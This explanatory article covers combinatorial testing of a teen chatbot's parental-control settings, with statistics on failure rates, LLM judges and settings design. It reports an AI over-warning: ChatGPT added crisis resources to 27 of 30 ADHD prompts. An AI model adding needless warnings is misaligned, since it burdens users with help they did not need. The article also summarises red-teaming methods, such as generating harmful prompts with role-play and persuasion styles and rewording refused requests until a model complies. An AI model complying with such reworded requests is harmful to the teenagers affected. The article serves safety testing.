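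Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, used bug reports from the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and compared them with an earlier study of medical device recalls. The table shows the cumulative share of failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions:

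| Conditions | Medical devices (109 recalls) | Browser (194 bugs) | Server (171 bugs) | NASA system (329 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | |

No failure in these four sets took more than six conditions to trigger. If ChatGPT's settings failed in the same pattern as the Apache server, the seven-row array would include the triggers of at least 70% of failures, and the twelve-row array at least 89%.

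Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) report in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* that the method can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. Testing 12 configurations instead of 2,048 is a 171-fold reduction.

The main reason to doubt that a chatbot would follow the same pattern is that these studies cover conventional software. There, a plausible cause of the pattern is the way programmers write conditions. Kuhn and colleagues found that, of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved one or two. A feature gate is code of this kind, so the data are a reasonable guide to gates such as the one for Voice Mode. But a language model's reply can depend on every instruction, memory and message it receives, and no programmer-written conditions limit how many of them matter.

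The sample is also selective. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to classify, and the browser sample included only bugs that developers had rated critical, verified and fixed. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that people may have found the easier bugs first. A failure that requires a combination of eight settings would seldom occur, and whoever saw it might not be able to identify the cause. The number of settings involved may also be overcounted in some cases, because some server reports listed a whole set of configuration settings when only one or two may have mattered.

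Kuhn and colleagues warn that even for conventional software, testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. Any three settings have eight combinations, so the seven-row array must miss at least one for every set of three, which adds up to at least 165 of the 1,320 triples. Similarly, the twelve-row array can't cover every combination of four settings, since each set of four has 16.

A covering array also gives every combination equal weight, although some are much more common or more dangerous than others. Testers should include the configurations that many families use and any that could cause serious harm, even if they add no new coverage.

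A test can cover a combination of settings and still miss the failure. The prompt has to involve what the settings control. For example, turning image generation off makes no difference to a conversation about homework unless someone asks for a picture. The order of events can also matter, and because a model's replies vary, one good reply doesn't show that the combination is safe.

### Combinatorial tests of language models

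Kuhn and colleagues distinguish two uses of covering arrays. A tester can run the same tests on different configurations of a product, or keep the configuration fixed and vary the inputs. Most combinatorial tests of language models have done the second, by varying the prompt.

In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023) tested two early models, T5 and LLaMA, on yes-or-no questions in which they had replaced words with synonyms. They used covering arrays to make sure that every pair of synonyms occurred together.

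In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions on eight subjects. They asked each question in its original form and with its options rearranged in six ways, which together put any three options in every possible order. At least one rearrangement changed the model's answer on 21% of questions in marketing, the lowest share of any subject, and 98% in algebra, the highest.

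The researchers also tried all 23 possible rearrangements on four of the subjects. Using only the six chosen ones, they found 78% to 100% of the inconsistent questions they found with all 23. In business ethics, for example, they found 63 of 70.

These figures probably overstate the effect of order. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes changed its answer to a question even when the order stayed the same, but they didn't report a comparison with asking the unchanged question seven times. In algebra, the model got 21% right, which is no better than guessing. A model that guessed at random would give the same answer to all seven versions of a question only once in 4,096 questions, so the 98% may mostly reflect that the model didn't know the answers.

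Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to safety in *ASTRAL*. They had a language model write harmful requests that combined 14 subjects, such as self-harm and drug abuse, with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. Another model judged whether each reply was safe. In a check on 706 replies, the judge they chose was right about 93% of the time.

The researchers tested all 420 combinations with three prompts each, or 1,260 prompts in total, although ASTRAL can cover every pair with 84 combinations and 252 prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a covering array finds the same failures with fewer prompts, but it does show that varied prompts are useful. For most of the seven models tested, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions produced more than twice as many unsafe replies as the same number of prompts from an existing collection. Role-play was the most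 effective style overall, which is a further reason to test personas.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a later study, described harmful prompts by features such as subject, politeness, slang and misspellings, and compared its own way of choosing combinations with three others. Its method starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that get the worst replies, and recombines their features. The others were ASTRAL, random selection, and an array that covered every set of four features.

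On six models, the covering array found about as many failures as random selection. ASTRAL beat both on only two models. STELLAR found failures at an average of 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative, so a guided search is probably the better choice for a tester who wants as many bad replies as possible from a limited budget.

Covering arrays are still useful. Failures were common in this experiment, with 27% of STELLAR's tests failing even on GPT-5-Chat, the safest of the six models. Random prompts will find plenty of failures in those conditions. An array is more useful when a failure is rare and depends on a particular combination, because random selection can take a long time to reach the last few combinations. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with ten settings of four values each, where 151 planned tests cover every triple but random selection needs more than 900. A guided search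 also can't guarantee that it has tried every pair. On the weaker models, random selection and the covering array found a wider variety of failures than STELLAR did.

In *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) varied settings instead of prompts. They modelled the options developers use to control how a language model generates text, such as how much randomness to allow. These options had about 9.37 trillion valid configurations after accounting for constraints, so they tested samples that covered every pair of options, along with a random sample for comparison. They measured energy use, speed and the accuracy of the generated code, but not safety.

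| Study | What varied | How the researchers chose combinations | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garn and colleagues | Synonyms in the prompt | Every pair | Consistency of answers |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Order of options in the prompt | Every order of any three | Consistency of answers |
| Ugarte and colleagues | Subject, style and persuasion in the prompt | All combinations | Unsafe replies |
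| Sorokin and colleagues | Features of the prompt | Every set of four, random selection and guided search | Unsafe replies |
| Zine and colleagues | Text-generation settings | Every pair and random selection | Energy, speed and accuracy |

None of these studies varied a consumer chatbot's safety settings. The closest is Abdulkadir's experiment with safety instructions and filters, which was small enough to cover all 48 configurations.

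A tester who wants to know how settings affect safety should send the same prompts to every configuration. Otherwise, a bad reply could be due to the prompt or the settings. Common Sense Media's audit used 390 mental-health prompts. Sending each of them once to the twelve configurations that cover every triple of parental controls would take 4,680 runs. The whole audit used more than 4,000 prompts, so an outside group could run a test of that size. Sending the 390 prompts to all 2,048 configurations would take 798,720 runs.

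## Measuring failures and finding the settings responsible

Suppose a tester sends one prompt about crash dieting to each of the twelve configurations that cover every three-way combination of parental control settings, and all twelve replies are safe. This is weak evidence that the configurations are safe, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A configuration that gave harmful advice half the time would have a 50% chance of passing a single try.

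*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models flip between refusing and complying when given the same prompt repeatedly. The study ran prompts with five random seeds, which fix a model's random choices, and at several temperatures, which control how much randomness the model uses. The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. The models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to ChatGPT.

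The study recommends at least three replies per prompt. Three may be enough to learn what a model usually does, but not to find rare failures. A failure that occurs 2% of the time would show up at least once in three replies only about 6% of the time.

### How many replies a test needs

If a configuration fails with probability *p* and the replies are independent, the probability of *n* replies with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, a tester can set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. The answer is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three:

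| Replies with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If none of 300 replies is harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could be zero or nearly 1%. If teenagers had a million such conversations, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 harmful replies.

A tester who collects 300 replies from each of the twelve configurations has 3,600 in total. If a combination of settings occurs in only one configuration and fails 2% of the time, the tester has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰). If it fails 0.2% of the time, the chance is only 45%. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,500 replies per configuration, or 18,000 in all. A failure that depends on just two settings is easier to detect because every pair of values occurs in three configurations. That gives the tester 900 replies in which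 it could appear, and about an 84% chance of seeing it at least once even if it occurs only 0.2% of the time.

The 1% bound applies to each row separately. A tester who gets twelve clean rows and wants 95% confidence in all twelve bounds at once has to use a looser bound of about 1.8% for each.

The same arithmetic applies to pass marks. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, which describes the method behind Common Sense Media's audits, sets a minimum detection rate of 95% for clear crisis disclosures. To show with 95% confidence that a product meets this standard, a tester needs to try at least 59 disclosures and have the product detect them all. If the product misses one, the tester needs a larger sample.

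### Why repeating a prompt adds less than a new prompt

The rule of three assumes that each reply is an independent draw. Three hundred replies to 30 prompts aren't independent, because a prompt that causes one failure is likely to cause another.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) gives data on how strong this effect can be. The researchers reworded harmful requests that Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 had refused, and sent the new versions to the same models. Automated classifiers labelled 312 of the 3,417 replies, or 9%, as complying. The researchers then sent the prompts behind those 312 replies four more times, and about 80% of the new replies also complied. If the replies had been independent, only about 9% would have complied.

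These numbers imply a correlation of about *ρ* = 0.78 between replies to the same prompt. If a tester sends each prompt *m* times, *n* replies are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.78, three ways of collecting 300 clean replies give very different bounds:

| Plan | Equivalent independent replies | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, once each | 300 | 1% |
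| 100 prompts, three times each | 117 | 2.6% |
| 30 prompts, ten times each | 37 | 8% |

The correlation is a rough estimate, partly because the classifiers may have made the same mistake each time they read a similar reply. But the lesson for a fixed budget is clear enough: new prompts are worth more than repeats. (If the tester cares only about those 30 prompts, the 1% bound still holds for their average failure rate. It just doesn't extend to anything else a teenager might type.)

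Using a fresh account and a new chat for each run also helps to keep the replies independent.

### People and models as oracles

Counting failures requires an oracle, and the choice of oracle can change the conclusion. In the ChatGPT for Teens audit, Common Sense Media's testers checked each reply for several kinds of help. These are the results for the 201 prompts that, according to the group's psychiatrists, warranted a crisis resource:

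| What the reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT's responses got worse when judged by whether they mentioned a hotline, but better when judged by whether they mentioned a trusted adult. Neither is obviously the right test for every prompt, because a hotline matters more to a teenager with a plan for suicide than to one who feels low.

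An oracle should also count unnecessary warnings, because a test that only rewards referrals would miss them. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them.

Human raters can understand context that a simple checklist misses, but they are slow and don't always agree. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, three researchers judged whether each flagged prompt was still harmful and whether the model had really complied. Their agreement score was 0.557, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that publishes a failure rate based on human ratings should therefore publish the agreement score too.

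A model judge can score 3,600 replies quickly and cheaply, but its mistakes can easily outnumber the failures it is meant to find.

### How judge errors distort a small rate

Suppose 1% of a configuration's replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and 85% of the flags are false alarms.

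Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. If *θ* is the true rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, the measured rate is

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

A tester can reverse this to recover the true rate:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. To use it, a tester estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of replies that people have labelled.

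When failures are rare, the correction is only as good as the estimate of specificity. In the example, an error of one percentage point makes the result useless:

| Estimated specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 94% | −0.2% |
| 95% (the true value) | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2.2% |

Estimating specificity to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 harmless replies labelled by hand. Having people check every reply the judge flags is usually more practical. They also need to check a sample of the replies it passes to estimate how many failures it missed.

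Moshood and colleagues checked all 312 replies flagged as apparent failures and confirmed only 19, or 6.1%. The classifiers weren't to blame for all the others, because in 159 cases the automatic rewording had removed the request's original harmful intent. In 94 of the 135 cases where the prompt was still harmful or possibly harmful, human reviewers decided that the model hadn't really complied. The researchers didn't check the replies that the classifiers had passed, so the true number of failures could be higher.

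### A rule that compares configurations

Testers often can't say exactly what a good reply looks like, but they can say how two sets of replies should compare. Metamorphic testing, a method from software testing, checks whether such comparisons hold. One useful rule for safety settings is that turning on a protection, with everything else unchanged, should not raise the rate of harmful replies.

To apply the rule, a tester sends the same prompts with the protection off and then on, using fresh accounts each time. Someone who doesn't know which configuration produced each reply scores them all. If the rate is higher with the protection on, and the gap is too large for chance to explain easily, the tester investigates. Applying this rule would have revealed the problem in Litvak's phishing experiment, where adding security wording to an already security-focused assistant made it miss more phishing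 emails.

Detecting a small increase in the failure rate takes many replies. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate, a tester needs about 2,300 independent replies in each configuration. Using the same prompts in both configurations may reduce this number.

One advantage of comparisons over single rates is that false alarms largely cancel if the judge makes the same kinds of errors in both configurations. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0.85 for the judge in the earlier example, so it has the right sign but is slightly too small.

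If the judge's accuracy differs between configurations, a comparison can make the safer one look less safe. Suppose a persona halves the true rate of harmful replies from 2% to 1%, but its slang causes the judge to flag more harmless replies, lowering its specificity from 98% to 95%. With a sensitivity of 90% in both cases, the measured rate of harmful replies rises from 3.8% to 5.9%.

Fiedler found that a judge's accuracy can vary widely with the model whose answers it marks. Two judge models marked answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, where 0 means no better than chance, the judges scored 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. In one comparison, a correction that assumed equal accuracy ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Although the study covered exam answers rather than safety, comparing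 safety settings also requires people to label a sample of replies from each configuration.

The most important exception to the comparative rule is crisis help. A filter might stop instructions for self-harm but also block replies that contain a hotline number. If the tester counts a missing hotline number as harmful, the measured rate of harm may rise when the filter is on, even though the filter keeps some dangerous advice from reaching the teenager. But if the tester counts only dangerous advice, a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score. Reporting two rates is better, one for dangerous advice and one for crisis prompts that got no help.

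Testers can also raise a false alarm by leaving blocked prompts out of the failure rate. Suppose 100 prompts produce five harmful replies with a protection off. With it on, the product blocks 50 of the prompts, and the other 50 produce four harmful replies. The rate per reply rises from 5% to 8%, but the rate per prompt falls from 5% to 4%. The rate per prompt is the right one here because the number of prompts is the same in both configurations.

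### Finding the settings responsible

Suppose a tester sends the same 300 prompts about extreme dieting to each row of the twelve-row array, and rows 1, 7 and 8 each produce 30 harmful replies (10%) while the other nine produce three each (1%).

The three bad rows have only two values in common: Reduce sensitive content is off and saved memories are on. No other row has both. This makes the pair a good suspect, and a simple model supports it:

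failure rate = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂

Here *x*₁ is 1 if Reduce sensitive content is off, *x*₂ is 1 if memory is on, and each is 0 otherwise. The model fits the results exactly when *b*₀ is 1%, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are zero, and the interaction term *b*₁₂ is 9 percentage points. This means that turning off Reduce sensitive content or turning on memory alone doesn't change the failure rate, but doing both raises it from 1% to 10%.

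However, a model with no interactions fits just as well. The tester can calculate an apparent effect for each setting by subtracting the average failure rate of its six minus rows from that of its six plus rows:

| Setting | Apparent effect of changing it from the default |
|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | +4.5 points |
| Saved memories | −4.5 points |
| Improve the model, Codex network access, Cloud browser, Image generation, Study hours, Quiet hours | +1.5 points each |
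| Health, Voice Mode, Study mode | −1.5 points each |

These eleven effects reproduce all twelve failure rates exactly. Image generation and Voice Mode have no effect in the example, but a tester who trusted the eleven effects would conclude that turning off image generation makes dieting advice more dangerous and turning off Voice Mode makes it safer.

The array has too few rows to separate the effects of single settings from interactions. With eleven settings, there are 11 single effects, 55 possible interactions between pairs and one baseline rate, or 67 unknowns, but only twelve failure rates to estimate them from. The interaction between memory and Reduce sensitive content therefore makes each of the other nine settings appear to have an effect of its own. With 300 independent replies per row, these false 1.5-point effects are already large enough to pass a standard significance test,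 and collecting more replies in the same rows would only make them look more certain.

The tester therefore needs new configurations. One option is to start from a row that fails and change one setting at a time. Here are the invented results for row 7, with 200 replies for each version:

| Change to row 7 | Harmful replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Turn Reduce sensitive content on | 2 |
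| Turn saved memories off | 2 |
| Change any one of the other nine settings | About 20 each time |

Only two changes remove the problem, so the failure needs both settings. The twelve versions take 2,400 replies.

Testers should change all eleven settings, including those already at their defaults. Row 7 differs from the default configuration in six settings, and a tester who reset only those six would never change memory, which is already at its default. A tester who started from the defaults and changed one setting at a time would see the failure as soon as they turned off Reduce sensitive content, and would wrongly blame that setting alone.

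As a final check, the tester returns the other nine settings to their defaults and tests all four combinations of the two suspected settings. If only one combination fails, the tester has confirmed the interaction and found a simple way for engineers to reproduce the failure.

This search can fail if a configuration has two separate problems. Fixing either one leaves the other, so no single change seems to help. The tester then has to change settings in pairs, or start from another failing row.

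The tester can also run twelve more rows with every plus and minus reversed. This flips the sign of each setting but leaves the product of any two settings unchanged, so the nine false effects cancel when the tester averages the two sets of rows. The 24 rows still can't separate all the pairs from one another, so the one-at-a-time search is more useful once a tester has a failing row.

The need for an interaction term can also depend on whether a statistical model adds or multiplies effects. Suppose the failure rate is 1% at the default settings, 2% with either of two changes alone, and 4% with both. An additive model predicts 3% with both changes, so there is an interaction of one percentage point. A multiplicative model predicts 4%, because each change doubles the rate, so there is no interaction. Testers should report all four rates so that readers can see the risk whichever model is used.

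### What the two audits left untested

Neither of Common Sense Media's audits used a design like this, so they can't show which settings caused most of the failures they found.

The ChatGPT for Teens audit did not cover the tone settings, Voice Mode, group chats or image generation. The tone settings are the most surprising omission, because Common Sense Media said when the product launched that it would need to evaluate whether they create more emotional engagement. According to the audit, one of the welcome screens invites teenagers to choose a colour and voice that match their "vibe", so many teenagers may change a setting that the testers left at its default.

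The audit found that ChatGPT often talked like a friend even at the default tone. It told one tester, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The results don't show whether a warmer tone would make such replies more common.

Voice Mode may use a different model from text chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* announced a new voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, and new voices on October 15, 2026, about a week after the audit came out. If the auditors had tested Voice Mode in September, they would soon have had to test it again. If a teenager and an adult can join the same group chat, a tester also needs to know whose age mode and memories apply.

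A small follow-up could fill much of this gap. Warmth and enthusiasm have three values each, and a conversation can be spoken or typed, and private or in a group. That makes 36 combinations, of which the auditors tested one. Nine are enough to cover every pair of values, assuming the product allows them all.

The Grok audit has the opposite problem. Common Sense Media varied many settings but published little about which ones it combined. The three surfaces, two plans, five kinds of output and two Kids Mode values it describes would make 60 combinations. Some may not exist, and readers can't tell which of the others the testers tried. The testers also didn't use the Android app.

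### Why a before-and-after test can't isolate the teen mode

Common Sense Media calls the launch of ChatGPT for Teens a "natural experiment", because its testers ran the same prompts before and after. The comparison shows what changed for a teenager between July and September, but not whether the teen mode or an update to the underlying model caused the change.

OpenAI released such an update during the first round of testing, which ran on Plus accounts until August 17. It had begun rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol to paid plans on July 9. On August 6, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), Plus and Pro users got a revised version that gave more direct answers and left out unnecessary detail. OpenAI had also trained this version to encourage teenagers to connect with people they trust.

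This update could explain two of the audit's findings at least as well as the teen mode could. Replies after the launch were about half as long as before, and the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Shorter replies might also have less room for a hotline number. The update could explain more of the change if more of the earlier replies came from the old version, but the audit doesn't give the date of each run.

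Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. If each percentage comes from one reply to each of the 201 prompts, the margin of error on a before-and-after difference is about nine points, or less if the same prompts tend to get similar replies. The ten-point drop in hotline mentions is therefore probably real, but the three-point drop in resources of any kind could easily be chance.

There were also large changes in opposite directions that the overall figures don't show. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies to the depression prompts before the launch and 3% afterwards. For substance use, the share rose from 4% to 58%. Changes this large are unlikely to be random, but they could come from the model, the teen mode or both.

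One improvement would be to run the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods. If hotline mentions on those accounts fell from 30% to 22% (invented figures), eight points of the teenagers' ten-point drop would probably be due to changes that affected everyone, leaving two points specific to teenagers. But the August 6 update included special training for users under 18, so even those two points might not come from the teen mode.

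It would be better to compare teen accounts with and without the mode on the same day. OpenAI rolled the mode out gradually, so for a while some teen accounts had it and others didn't. If OpenAI chose the accounts at random and they all used the same model, a difference between the two groups would be good evidence of the mode's effect. OpenAI is in the best position to run this test because it can control both the mode and the model.

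The Grok audit has a similar weakness. Common Sense Media reports that, during its testing, xAI moved image generation behind its paid plan and then restricted the editing of images of real people. A difference between a November test and a January test could come from the settings or from these changes.

### Which safety claims outsiders can test

Outside testers cannot check some safety claims, however many replies they collect. Moshood and colleagues measured how common such claims are in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the documents in which the companies describe each model's abilities, risks and test results. They found 56 claims about mental health and self-harm, violence and other harmful content, and bias. A tester could check 29 of them (52%) by sending prompts and reading the replies.

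Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or company tests that outsiders can't observe or repeat. Six described one component, such as a guardrail, separately from the rest of the system. No prompt could objectively confirm or contradict the last three. The claims about components most resemble the problem with settings, because a parent or auditor sees only the combined result of the model, its instructions and its filters.

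The researchers then checked whether an existing set of safety prompts covered the testable claims:

| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified in the two system cards | 56 |
| Testable by prompting | 29 |
| Covered by at least one of the existing prompts | 17 |
| Covered, and a harmful reply would count against the claim | 9 |
| Contradicted by at least one confirmed failure | 6 |

A harmful reply isn't evidence against every safety claim. One system card states that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so occasional compliance is consistent with that claim.

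Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts, so the researchers found the six contradicted claims only by varying the wording. But a single confirmed failure was enough to contradict a claim, so six out of nine is not a failure rate. The 19 confirmed failures came from 11 of the 167 pairs of model and original prompt that the researchers could test. The researchers used the models with default settings and no system prompt, so the study provides no evidence about age modes or personas.

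Research on AI agents, which can use tools such as email, suggests that existing tests miss many failures too. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules that stopped the failures in three existing benchmarks, then gave those rules to agents and generated new situations. An automated judge still rated more than 20% of the new cases unsafe. Some of these failures may have occurred because the agents didn't follow the rules, rather than because the benchmarks had missed a problem.

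Moshood and colleagues label a claim "not covered" if no prompt tested it and "no counterexample observed" if prompts tested it and none contradicted it. They don't describe any claim as verified. The same labels would work for combinations of settings. In the ChatGPT for Teens audit, every combination that involves a changed tone setting, Voice Mode or a group chat would be "not covered".

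## Designing settings that conflict less

A product team can reduce the number of untested combinations by offering fewer settings, in addition to having testers run more tests. Each toggle the team removes halves the number of possible combinations.

### Removing settings that few people need

The best evidence on needless settings comes from server software. In a study published in 2015, Xu, Jin and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, examined how people configure four systems: a commercial storage product that they call Storage-A, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and Hadoop, which processes large sets of data. For the first three, they counted how often users changed each setting from its default:

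| | Storage-A | Apache | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings studied | 412 | 90 | 221 |
| Changed by more than half of users | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Changed by fewer than 1% of users | 54.1% | 31.1% | 49.8% |
| Changed by nobody | 23.3% | 23.3% | 33.0% |

The Storage-A figures are the most reliable because they cover every customer on one version of the product. The other figures come from files that users posted online, often while asking for help.

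Xu and colleagues calculate that Storage-A's maker could hide or remove 51.9% of the product's 412 settings and simplify 19.7% of the rest, while affecting fewer than 1% of users. About 198 settings would remain.

Unused settings accumulate because adding a setting is easier than deciding what the product should do. Hadoop's developers made one value configurable because they weren't sure what it should be, and researchers found no sign that anyone had changed it. Storage-A's developers added an average of 13.65 settings per release and removed an average of 1.87.

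The researchers also read 620 problem reports from the four systems. Depending on the system, 17% to 49% came from people who couldn't find or set the right option. Among the configuration errors they could check, 18% to 53% occurred because users kept an unsuitable default. Some Hadoop users lost data when their machines restarted because Hadoop stored it in a temporary folder by default. Removing a setting therefore helps only if its default value is a good one.

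The study covers software that professional administrators run, and its data can't show that fewer settings lead to fewer errors. Its cut-off for removing settings is also a poor fit for AI products, because one percent of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly teenage users is a million people, and a safety setting that few families change may still be important. If OpenAI removed the switch for "Reduce sensitive content" and left the safeguard on, it would halve the number of combinations, though parents of older teenagers would lose a choice. Removing Quiet hours because few parents used them would also remove the protection.

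Designers can merge some settings with almost no loss of function. Study mode and Study hours could become one setting with the values "never", "during set hours" and "always". This would remove the redundant case in which both are on and reduce ChatGPT's 2,048 configurations to 1,536.

Other settings could move to an advanced page. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* describes configuration as an interface through which users answer questions, and many parents won't know how to answer one about Codex network access. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* tells parents they can probably ignore that setting for now. Testers would still have to include hidden settings, though, because hiding a setting doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

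### Presets and forbidden combinations

A team can replace most of the remaining switches with a few presets, such as one for younger teenagers, one for older teenagers and one for homework only. With those three presets, a tester with a budget of 3,600 replies could collect 1,200 for each, instead of 300 for each row of a twelve-row array. If none of the replies were harmful, the upper bound on each failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.25%. The tests would also cover the exact configurations that families use.

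Presets prevent failures in combinations that nobody tested, but they give users less choice. A parent who likes the preset for older teenagers but objects to image generation would have to accept both or neither. One compromise is to let users set a few feature gates separately. Three presets with Voice Mode and image generation each on or off make twelve configurations, few enough to test all of them. A preset can't prevent conflicts with settings outside it, such as ChatGPT's tone controls.

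If tests reveal a harmful combination of settings, the team can block it until engineers fix the cause. Suppose the invented dieting failure were real, and ChatGPT gave more harmful advice when saved memories were on and "Reduce sensitive content" was off. The software could turn off saved memories whenever a parent turned off "Reduce sensitive content", and display the reason. The rule would have to apply everywhere a parent can change a setting, including in a conversation with ChatGPT.

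Forbidding that one pair of values rules out 512 of the 2,048 configurations, most of which a family could have good reason to want. A 17-year-old who needs frank answers about wartime atrocities for a history project would lose either those answers or the AI's memory of earlier work.

Broad prohibitions can block more than intended. In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms. In his veto message, which appears in a California Legislature bill analysis, Newsom warned that such broad restrictions could unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors.

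### Resolving settings in one place

If every surface works out the settings for itself, the results can differ, as they did when Copilot respected confidentiality labels in the inbox but not in Sent Items. A single service can do the work for all of them:

1. It reads the account's age category and the choices made by the parent, the school and the teenager.
2. It applies the precedence rules and the list of forbidden combinations.
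3. It sends each surface one final value for every setting, with a version number.
4. The surface enforces those values and records the version number with each reply.

Because this service is ordinary code, engineers can run all 2,048 configurations through it in seconds and compare the results with the written rules. This catches shadowed settings and gaps in the precedence rules before any model is involved, though it doesn't test the model's behaviour. The version number later helps testers identify which settings produced a bad reply.

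The main drawback of a central settings service is the risk to privacy. One service would hold a child's age category, parent link, school membership and health setting, so a leak would reveal more. The service can limit this by sending each surface only what it needs. For example, it can send the image generator the setting that turns images off without revealing that the user is 14. If the central service fails, every surface can also fail.

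### Showing which protections are in force

A linked teenager can already see which of the parent's settings are on. But a setting can be on and have no effect, either because Quiet hours cover the whole study period or because the chat began before the parent changed the setting. A more useful display would show which value applies in the current conversation and why, such as "Study mode is off here because this chat began before your parent turned it on."

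This prevents misunderstandings more than bad replies, since the model may still not follow an instruction that the display correctly reports as present.

A complete display would also reveal more than some people want to share. It might show a parent which persona a teenager has chosen, or a teenager that starting a Project avoids Study mode. Teenagers can probably find such gaps by trial and error, so parents would gain more from the information.

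### When a setting can't be read

Suppose the settings service stops responding at 5 p.m. ChatGPT could apply the strictest value of every setting, or keep the last value it received:

| Situation before the failure | Strictest value | Last known value |
|---|---|---|
| Parent turned Voice Mode off last month | Off, as intended | Off, as intended |
| Parent allows Voice Mode | Off, so the teen loses it | On, as intended |
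| Parent turned on "Reduce sensitive content" a minute ago | On, as intended | Possibly off, so the new restriction is missing |
| Quiet hours start at 10 p.m. | ChatGPT blocked from 5 p.m. | ChatGPT blocked from 10 p.m., as intended |
| New account with no saved values | Strict settings | Nothing to apply |

During a short failure, the last saved value is usually still right. Suppose there are a million linked accounts and 1% of parents change a particular setting each day (an invented figure). After an hour, the saved value would be wrong for about 400 accounts. If half of those parents had tightened the setting, about 200 teenagers would have less protection than their parents had chosen. Turning Voice Mode off everywhere instead would take it away from every teenager allowed to use it, perhaps 900,000.

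After a week, though, up to 70,000 saved values could be out of date. A sensible rule is to keep the last known value for a fixed time, perhaps an hour, and then switch to the stricter value. Settings that guard against serious harm could switch sooner. OpenAI already takes the stricter option when it is unsure of a user's age, which reduces privacy for the adults it misclassifies.

Two services can also disagree. For example, the age system might classify an account as an adult's while the parental controls still list a linked parent. The teen protections should stay on until someone has checked, because the newer record, though usually more reliable, could be wrong here. OpenAI tells families whose accounts show "conflicting linking information" to contact its support team, but doesn't specify which settings apply in the meantime.

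For some settings, no value is stricter than the others. For example, if ChatGPT can't confirm that a parent is still linked to a teenager's account, sending an alert could reveal the teenager's crisis to someone they have deliberately unlinked, but holding it back could delay help. ChatGPT could show the teenager crisis resources immediately and send the alert once it has confirmed the link.

Strict settings can also block help in a crisis. If a failure left Quiet hours on permanently, a suicidal teenager would be locked out of ChatGPT even at 5 p.m. The same can happen during normal Quiet hours at night, because OpenAI mentions no exception for emergencies.

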